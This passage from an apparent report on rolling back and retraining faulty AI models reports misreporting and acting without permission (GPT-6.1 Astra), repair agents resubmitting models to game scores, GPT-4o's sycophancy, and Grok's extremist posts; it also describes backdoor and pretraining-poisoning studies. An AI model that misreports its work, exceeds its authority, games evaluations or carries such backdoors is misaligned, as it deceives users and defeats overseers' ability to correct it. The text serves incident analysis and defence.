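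OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about using the affected models. He estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a desire for power. If a model had mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and lost reward each time, it could have learned to stop mentioning it without any visible change in OpenAI's overall measures. Even a small share of a large run can also be a lot of training. If the run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, 1.5% of it would be 150 billion tokens.

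Correcting the reward code may not be enough to keep the problem out of the next model. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview at an early stage on transcripts from older models, and Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of previous ones. A model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning could pass on that behavior through those texts. A checkpoint that predates the error in its own training run may therefore still be affected, so the developer has to check which models produced its training data before concluding that it is unaffected.

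## Rolling back a model that is already in service

On a service with millions of users, finding the fault in a model and moving everyone back to the earlier version can take days. One of the best-documented rollbacks took place in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Infobae, one user wrote that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

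The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the model to flatter users. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

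OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new version had been trained to improve, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well even if its answers had become worse.

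The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they didn't identify the problem as flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and released the update because the trial users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the fault clearly from its monitoring and user feedback. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" that day. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday, Altman announced that the rollback was complete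 for free users but still under way for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

The new system prompt took effect quickly because OpenAI didn't have to load any weights. But it only counteracted a habit the model had learned in training. The rollback replaced the weights with a set that hadn't gone through that training.

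### Where the time went

Recovery time is the time it takes to detect the fault, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. OpenAI gives dates rather than exact times, so the figures below are approximate.

| Part | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Release begins, Thursday 24 April | Fault is clear, Sunday 27 April | 3 days |
| Decision | Sunday 27 April | Rollback begins, Monday 28 April | Up to 1 day |
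| Execution | Monday 28 April | Rollback largely complete, Tuesday 29 April | 1 day |

Detection took about three of the five days. Even if OpenAI could have switched versions in 15 minutes, the target proposed earlier for a model on standby, some users would still have had the faulty version for about four days. A test that caught the flattery before release would have prevented all five days of exposure. OpenAI has since said it is adding tests for flattery to its release process and will let volunteers try some updates first.

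Automated monitoring can help developers detect a fault sooner if the fault affects something they already measure. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that monitoring software detected an increase in content flags.

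### Faults outside the weights

Restoring old weights doesn't help if the fault is in the software around them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so the harm was concentrated. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

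On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs (Google's AI chips) began to corrupt some answers. Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in replies to English questions. At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing each token, which sometimes excluded the most probable token because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. An older workaround had been hiding the bug, but Anthropic had removed it, believing the underlying problem was fixed.

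The weights of the affected models were sound. The TPU setting and the token-selection code caused no problems on Amazon's and Google's platforms, which offered the same models. A fresh copy of Sonnet 4 on the misconfigured servers would have produced the same stray characters. Anthropic had to correct the routing rules, undo the wrong setting and roll back the token-selection code. It then switched to a slightly slower token-selection method that avoided the compiler bug.

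These faults were hard to detect because each affected different users at different times. Anthropic's evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. The routing fix was also slow to roll out. Anthropic released it on 4 September, but it took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platform and until 18 September to reach Amazon's.

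A fault in a model's instructions can do more harm than a fault in its servers. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code used by Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The update accidentally restored old instructions to match the tone of other people's posts and not to worry about offending people. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engineers found the responsible lines through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, then deleted the old code.

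xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. That is only partly convincing, because another model might have refused to write such posts under the same instructions. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Even so, reloading Grok's weights would have left the harmful instructions in place, and switching to an older model would have helped only if that model happened to resist them.

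### Reversals in 2026

The reversals that OpenAI and Anthropic documented in early 2026 also involved settings and software rather than weights. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third, Extended. On 4 February, it restored the reasoning time at Extended and left the intended reductions in place.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more cases. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long delays made the program seem frozen. Users soon complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Deciding what to do probably took longer than detecting the problem.

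A second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made earlier choices. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Rolling back to Opus 4.6 would therefore not have solved the problem. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that none of the three changes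 behind the complaints affected the weights.

| Fault | What the developer reversed or repaired | Time from release to repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Model version | About 5 days |
| o4-mini content flags | Model version | Less than a week until the rollback began |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing rules | 42 days on Anthropic's own platform |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | Server setting | 8 days |
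| Errors in Claude's token selection | Token-selection code | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Grok's extremist posts | Instructions | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot |
| Shorter reasoning in GPT-5.2 | Reasoning setting | 25 days |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Default setting | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Program code | 15 days |
| Short answers in Claude Code | System prompt | 4 days |

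Before restoring old weights, a developer should run the current weights with the previous software and instructions. If the fault disappears, the weights probably don't need replacing. Running the same weights on another platform is also a useful check.

### A rollback procedure

These cases suggest the following procedure for a fault in the weights. Most of it also applies to software and instructions.

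1. Stop the rollout. Keep the faulty version from reaching more users, and pause other updates so that they don't confuse the investigation.
2. Apply a quick mitigation. Change the system prompt, switch off the affected feature or, if the harm is serious, take the model out of service as xAI did.
3. Confirm that the earlier version is intact. Run the acceptance tests with the software and instructions that it will use in service.
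4. Move traffic in steps. Start with a small share of users and continue only if the restored version works normally.
5. Watch named measures. Choose them before the first step, along with the results that would stop the rollback.
6. Tell users what went wrong, which versions it affected and when they will get the earlier one.
7. Hold the faulty version for study. Keep its weights, software, instructions and test results together, and block it from returning to service.

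The third step needs care because prompts are often written for a particular model. Anthropic spends weeks adjusting Claude Code before each release, so an old model may work poorly with a new prompt. Restoring an old prompt is also risky because it may contain instructions the developer removed for good reason, as in the Grok case.

Moving traffic to the earlier version takes time when there are no spare chips. Suppose a service runs on 100 groups of servers, and each group needs 15 minutes to load the earlier version and restart. Switching five groups at a time keeps 95% of capacity available but takes 20 rounds, or 5 hours. Pausing for an hour after the first round and again halfway through brings the total to 7 hours. The faulty model stays in use during these pauses, so a rollback should usually have fewer of them than the release of a new, less familiar version, although a good mitigation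 makes a slower rollback safer.

The measures should include error rates, response times, refusals, content flags, and a direct test of the fault that prompted the rollback. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and normally gets one content flag per 1,000. One per cent of its traffic would produce about 10 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the restored version doubled the rate, the developer would see about 20 flags, which is hard to explain by chance. A 10% increase would add only one flag and go unnoticed. At full traffic, the same increase would raise the daily count from 1,000 to 1,100, about three standard deviations above normal. The developer should therefore keep monitoring these measures after all users have moved to the restored version.

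An average can hide a fault that affects only a few users severely. Anthropic's routing error initially affected fewer than one Sonnet 4 request in 100, but the same users tended to keep getting bad answers. Developers should compare the measures for each group of servers, type of chip and product, as well as for the whole service. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

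OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to explain the known limitations of later updates. But for the GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026, it showed the rates of factual error only in a chart without figures. xAI was more open when it changed Grok 4's instructions in July 2025 to correct further problems. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that it published the exact changes.

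Users also need updates while an investigation is under way. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on the company's public status site, recorded each stage of the response. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the last routing fix reached Amazon's platform. In the 2026 case, Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users cancelled their subscriptions and accused the company of pretending nothing was wrong.

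Keeping the faulty version lets engineers find the cause after the emergency. Anthropic discovered the effect of its instruction about short answers by removing lines from the system prompt and repeating its tests. Engineers can't do this if the rollback overwrote the only copy of the faulty prompt. They also need the faulty version to check that any new test would have caught the problem.

### Users who depend on one version

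Any version change, including a rollback, can disrupt people who have adapted to the current model. A business may have written prompts for a particular model and built software that relies on answers in a certain form. Version pinning lets the business keep using that model when the developer releases another. To pin a version, the business requests it by its fixed name instead of an alias. An alias is a general name that the developer can point to a newer version.

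When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, businesses that used the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" got the new version immediately, while OpenAI planned to release a version with a fixed, dated name in the following weeks. Anthropic and Google also offer both aliases and fixed names, according to Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026).

Pinning protects a business from a bad update, but it can keep the business on a faulty version after everyone else has moved back. Before a rollback, the developer should find out which customers have pinned the faulty version and either warn them or redirect their requests. Pinning also doesn't protect against faults in the developer's servers. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 affected requests for specific models whose weights hadn't changed.

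People who used ChatGPT had no such protection when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) notes that each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5, and that existing conversations reopened in the new model. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that the change broke some users' working routines and that others said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

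OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it by default. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* adds that a separate setting restored access to GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

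GPT-5 stayed in service and users could choose between the two, so this wasn't a rollback. Offering both versions suits a disagreement about style, but it would be a poor response to a dangerous fault because some users would keep choosing the faulty model. User demand is also an unreliable guide to safety, since trial users had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw in April.

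Keeping several versions in service takes chips that the developer could use for newer models, so it eventually retires the old ones. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so 15 days later, although businesses could still use it through the API, the interface that other software uses. In May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes similar complaints in November from users who considered GPT-6.2 worse than the model it was replacing.

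A developer that keeps the previous release on standby for a few weeks after each update could also let users choose that release while they adapt to the new one.

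## Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

A developer who finds that training has introduced a fault into a model's weights has three options. They can return to a checkpoint from before the fault, remove the cause and repeat the training from there. They can return to the base model and redo only post-training. Or they can keep the faulty weights and train the fault out. This last option is usually the cheapest, but it leaves the most doubt about whether the fault is gone.

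### What each option costs

Suppose a training run takes 90 days. A fault enters on day 60 and the developer finds it on day 90. Going back to day 60 means repeating 30 days of training, which is a third of the run's compute, and finishing on day 120. With 100,000 GPUs at $2 per hour each, the repeated training would cost $144 million. If the developer had found the fault on day 70, it would have repeated only 10 days, at a cost of $48 million.

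The developer also needs a checkpoint from shortly before the fault. Under the schedule proposed earlier, daily copies expire after two weeks, so by day 90 only weekly copies remain from around day 60. If the last weekly copy before the fault is from day 56, the developer has to repeat 34 days of training, and the four extra days cost $19 million. On a run this expensive, it makes sense to keep every daily copy, which for a one-trillion-weight model would take 1,260 TB and cost about $25,000 a month by the end of the run.

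Redoing only post-training usually costs less than repeating the whole run because post-training is usually shorter than base training. Olmo 3's post-training took about 9 of the 56 days. In the same proportion, a 90-day run would have about 75 days of base training and 15 of post-training, and repeating those 15 days would cost about $72 million. The saving shrinks as developers do more reinforcement learning. If post-training used as much compute as base training, redoing it would cost half as much as the whole run.

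In this example, though, the fault entered on day 60, during base training, so redoing post-training would start from a model that already had it.

| Option | Starting point | Training needed in the example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat training from before the fault | Day 60, or day 56 if only weekly copies remain | 30 to 34 days | Faults from before the checkpoint |
| Redo post-training | Base model, day 75 | 15 days | Any fault in the base model, including this one |
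| Train the fault out | Finished model, day 90 | Perhaps hours or days | Any part of the fault that the tests miss |

### Rewinding after loss spikes

Developers have long rewound training runs to deal with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. A well-known early case is PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model that Google described in 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training efficiency, reports that PaLM's engineers saw about 20 spikes. They recovered from each one by going back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch of data that had triggered the spike. The team that trained OPT, a Meta model from the same year, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

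A batch that causes a spike isn't necessarily bad. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-weight Ling model, attributes most spikes to an interaction between particular data and the optimizer's values at that moment. Changing the settings can also cause spikes, which in the *COPUS* experiments often followed an increase in batch size. The learning rate rose immediately, but Adam's average of squared gradients took a few steps to adjust, so the updates were briefly too large.

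The Ling team found a way to handle spikes without loading a checkpoint. When its software detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the data at random into later batches, so the model still learns from that data. Many spikes need no treatment. Narrow ones last only a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can reduce a model's test scores almost to the level of guessing. Some recent systems therefore roll back automatically only after a wide spike, as *COPUS* notes.

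Loss spikes are much easier to undo than most faults in behaviour. The training program records the loss at every step, so engineers know when the spike began and can return to a point just before it. But dishonesty or a hidden backdoor may not raise the loss at all. A model learning to imitate bad examples gets better at predicting them, so its loss falls as usual.

### Why a repeated run gives a different model

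Even with identical data, a repeated run can produce a model that behaves very differently because of the differences in hardware and random numbers described earlier.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on the same data with different seeds. The data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. During training, the researchers added an instruction to play an unexpected character, hoping the model would treat Hitler as a role rather than its normal identity. This worked in nine runs and failed in one. The researchers then told the nine successful models to be funny when role-playing and asked for their names. Some never answered "Hitler", and others did up to 90% of the time.

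A developer who removes the suspected cause of a fault and gets a sound model therefore can't be sure that the removal fixed it. The new model may also have faults that the old one lacked. Running a short stage with several seeds gives a better idea of the range of results, but few developers could afford to repeat 30 days of base training several times. If the developer chooses the run with the best score, that score may be due to luck, or the model may have a fault that the tests miss. The developer should test the chosen model again with questions that weren't used to choose it.

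It also helps to change as little as possible. If the developer deletes bad examples, all the later examples move forward and end up in different batches. Replacing them with clean examples in the same positions keeps the rest of the order intact.

Such comparisons take much less computation when full checkpoints are available. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) repeatedly resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, changing the data each time to see how different mixtures of bad data affect a model. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer values. A developer could test a suspected cause the same way, by running a short stretch of training with and without it.

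### Reversing emergent misalignment

Some of the strongest evidence that further training can remove a fault comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

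The researchers then trained the model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. On 44 questions chosen to provoke bad answers, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous case. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, the rate was 0.5%. The amount of data was tiny, though the paper gives it as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another. Thirty-five steps of four examples would be 140.

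The repair made every kind of misbehaviour less common in a broader set of tests, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may have suppressed the wider misbehaviour but left more of the original tendency to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues claim only that this type of fault is easy to reverse.

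Dubiński and colleagues found that even a much larger repair could leave part of the fault hidden. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they told it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code training, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero under the same instruction.

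That is a low rate, about 10 of the 2,400 answers in the test, and the repair clearly helped a lot. But the researchers knew to use programming prompts because they had planted the fault themselves. A developer who didn't know where a fault came from could approve the model after the usual tests without trying the one kind of request that still triggered the fault.

Examining a model's internal activity may reveal more than testing its answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into recognisable features, and found one associated with toxic characters. This feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. A developer could check for such a feature after a repair. Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were studying, so finding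 the right feature for an unknown fault would be harder.

In both experiments, the fault was also easier to undo than many real ones would be, because the researchers had just added it and could have removed it completely by reloading the weights from before the insecure-code training. Training a fault out is most useful when a lot of valuable training has happened since the fault began, and neither experiment tested that case.

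### Removing backdoors

A backdoor is a harder test because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and others, 2024) is the best-known early study of whether safety training removes backdoors. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), it found that some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. This could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

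Later results are mixed. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted backdoors in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights during supervised fine-tuning. When the trigger was present, the models complied with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. A backdoor could work more than 90% of the time before further training, but after ordinary preference training on clean data, the rate was close to zero for every model.

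However, the backdoor was easy to bring back. When the preference data also contained some poisoned examples, the two attacks together worked much better than either did alone, and in one version of the experiment the combination succeeded even though neither attack had much effect by itself. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. A developer who trains out a backdoor and later fine-tunes the model on data from an outside supplier could therefore reactivate it.

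Huang and colleagues tested a method for removing a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. The developer adds a second, known backdoor, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping this also removes the unknown one. Huang's team ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Adding the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the original trigger started to produce the second backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed most of the remaining original backdoors. In 35 of 40 detailed tests, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time by the end.

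Models with several backdoors were harder to repair. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once, adding another erased only about 36% of them. They also found traces of the original trigger inside one repaired model, although the model no longer acted on it. These traces are a reason not to treat normal behaviour as proof of removal, though they don't prove that the backdoor would return.

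The method is promising for a developer with no clean checkpoint. But Huang and colleagues could measure its success only because they knew the original triggers. A developer who used it on an unknown backdoor would have no direct way to tell whether it had worked.

### Automated repair of known faults

AI systems can now do much of the work of finding a repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, hallucination and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and testing them. Each attempt used one GPU for about half an hour.

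The agents could see their scores on three to five tests but not the questions. The researchers kept another test completely hidden and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. For each of the ten faults, the leading method improved on the original model's score on the hidden test. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in most of the longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a developer should use several different tests for the same fault.

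A smaller experiment is closer to the choice a developer faces after a failure. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The developers of Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, used over 1.4 million human judgements.

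The comparison probably makes the cheap repair look somewhat better than it was. Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the 65% result was the best of more than 50 attempts, so luck may have contributed. The audit also covered only the ten chosen faults, while Anthropic's full training has many other aims. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

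Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. A human team under pressure could make the same mistake by repeating a repair until the model passes.

The study offers little help with a fault that nobody has noticed, because the agents need a test that measures it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger, that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The developer would then trust a repair that had failed. Fixed tests reduce this risk for well-understood faults such as flattery, but someone still has to judge whether the tests cover the ways people will use the model.

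### When the base model is contaminated

Redoing post-training may not fix a fault in the base model. Developers train base models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can publish malicious text in the hope that developers will collect it.

Souly and colleagues tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

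A clean restore point is hard to find when poisoned documents are scattered through the training data. Suppose 250 of them are spread at random over the 75 days of base training in the earlier example. The chance that at least one appears on the first day is 97%, so almost every checkpoint will have been trained on some. A checkpoint from day 30 will have been trained on about 100. It might still be usable if the developer removed the other 150, since 100 documents failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. But that is only an inference from the results, and the developer would still have to repeat 60 of the 90 days of training.

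Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In experiments with Pythia, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Continued clean training slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the base-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They then put each model through clean supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, as a developer would when redoing post-training.

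In the largest model, with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It counted as working on a prompt if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. With the other kind of trigger, the rate after reinforcement learning was only 10.5%. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the final rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one, and 92.7% in the largest. All three are far smaller than leading commercial models, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues.

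Ordinary tests gave almost no sign of the problem. Without the trigger, the poisoned models practically never ran the command, and they were about as capable overall as clean models.

The backdoor could also mislead a developer who tested old checkpoints to find out when it arose. It rarely worked in the base model, which hadn't yet learned the format agents use, and became active only after fine-tuning. These tests would therefore suggest that the fault began in fine-tuning. The developer would return to the base model, repeat the clean post-training and get the same backdoor.

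Post-training may have failed here because it didn't contradict what the model had learned about the trigger. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoor produced harmful answers, which preference training directly discourages. Clean training is more likely to remove a fault if it includes examples of the correct behaviour in the situations where the fault appears, but including such examples is difficult when the developer doesn't know the trigger.

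If the data manifest shows that every available checkpoint was trained on some of the poisoned documents, the sure way to remove their influence is to train a new base model without them. If that costs too much, the developer can limit the damage without changing the weights, for example by having separate software check every command before an agent runs it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dishonest about its actions and continued without permission. Both faults would be difficult to correct with any of the three options. The model also sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint.

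The model had also become better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and it was less "lazy", OpenAI's term for giving up too easily. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and making it persist when a task becomes difficult.

If the same rewards taught the model to persist and to exceed its authority, retraining from an earlier checkpoint without them could lose the improvement along with the fault. OpenAI would need to change the rewards so that the model keeps working on a difficult task but stops when it needs permission. If both faults arose in post-training, it could try this from the base model without repeating pre-training, the longest stage.

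Training the faults out of the finished model would be quicker. Testers can measure misreporting by comparing the agent's reports with a log of its actions, and can count how often it exceeds its instructions. But this approach is risky for a model that already misreports its work. The model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble the tests, much as the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code showed some of their misbehaviour only on programming prompts.

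OpenAI decided not to release the model and, according to the Journal, will concentrate on making future models safer. The company can use the saved GPT-6.1 Astra to check its new tests, whichever checkpoint those future models start from.

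## What restoring a model does not undo

The changes a faulty model made to the world remain after a restored model replaces it. Some of those changes may be on the developer's own systems, because an AI agent stores much of what it relies on outside its weights.

### Restoring an agent's state

Agent state includes an agent's memory of earlier work, its files, its credentials and its open tasks. If a developer rolls back only the weights, the earlier model inherits this state. It may read notes the faulty model wrote and carry on with the same plan. The developer can also restore the agent state from a copy saved before the trouble began, but this does not reverse changes outside the agent.

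Restoring an agent's saved state can bring back permissions that someone has since withdrawn. Suppose the state lists who may receive confidential documents, and the company takes a departing employee off the list on Tuesday. Restoring Monday's state puts that person back on it. This risk applies to permissions that the agent's own software stores. A password that an outside service has cancelled stays cancelled, because the service checks it each time. Restoring old state can also lead an agent to repeat work, since that state has no record of what the agent did after the save.

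*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. Some save only the agent's conversation and progress, some save its project files, and some save a whole virtual machine, including its running programs. The researchers found no general method in these systems for checking that outside conditions still held after a restore. They then tested five of them (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B) on 347 tasks each, restoring a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs and looking for five kinds of failure.

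| Failure | Example | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent's notes record that a file passed its checks, but the file comes back in an older, unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a security fix and the files from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the save | A mailing list still includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
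| Repeated work turns out differently | A random selection of tests finds a defect the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
| The agent acted outside the system after the save | The agent has no record of a payment and sends it again | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task, so many of the most common failures may be ordinary reliability problems. The 2.3% is low mainly because few of the test tasks could have a lasting effect outside the system. An agent that sends emails and pays bills all day would be more exposed. The researchers also built attacks from 30 of the failures, assuming the agent was following a malicious set of instructions, and all 30 worked.

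Saving more of the system solves only part of the problem. E2B, which saves the whole virtual machine, had no failures from missing or mismatched parts, but repeated work still turned out differently in 175 of its 347 runs.

Wu and colleagues recommend saving exact values instead of words whose meaning depends on when the agent reads them. They found 1,357 such references in their runs, most often "now", which means a different time after a restore. They also suggest saving the procedure the agent was following and the conditions for success, so that a repeated run has fewer ways to go wrong. For actions in outside services, they recommend permanent records and safeguards against carrying out the same request twice. The study doesn't measure how well these remedies work.

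### A payment sent twice

Suppose an agent has permission to pay one invoice for $4,800. It crashes just after sending the money, and an engineer restores it to its state just before the payment.

| Time | Event | Agent's saved record | Total paid by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The user approves the payment and the program saves a checkpoint | Approved, not yet paid | $0 |
| 9:01 | The agent sends the payment | Approved, not yet paid | $4,800 |
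| 9:02 | The agent crashes before the next save | Approved, not yet paid | $4,800 |
| 9:10 | An engineer restores the 9:00 checkpoint | Approved, not yet paid | $4,800 |
| 9:11 | The agent sends the payment again | Approved, not yet paid | $9,600 |

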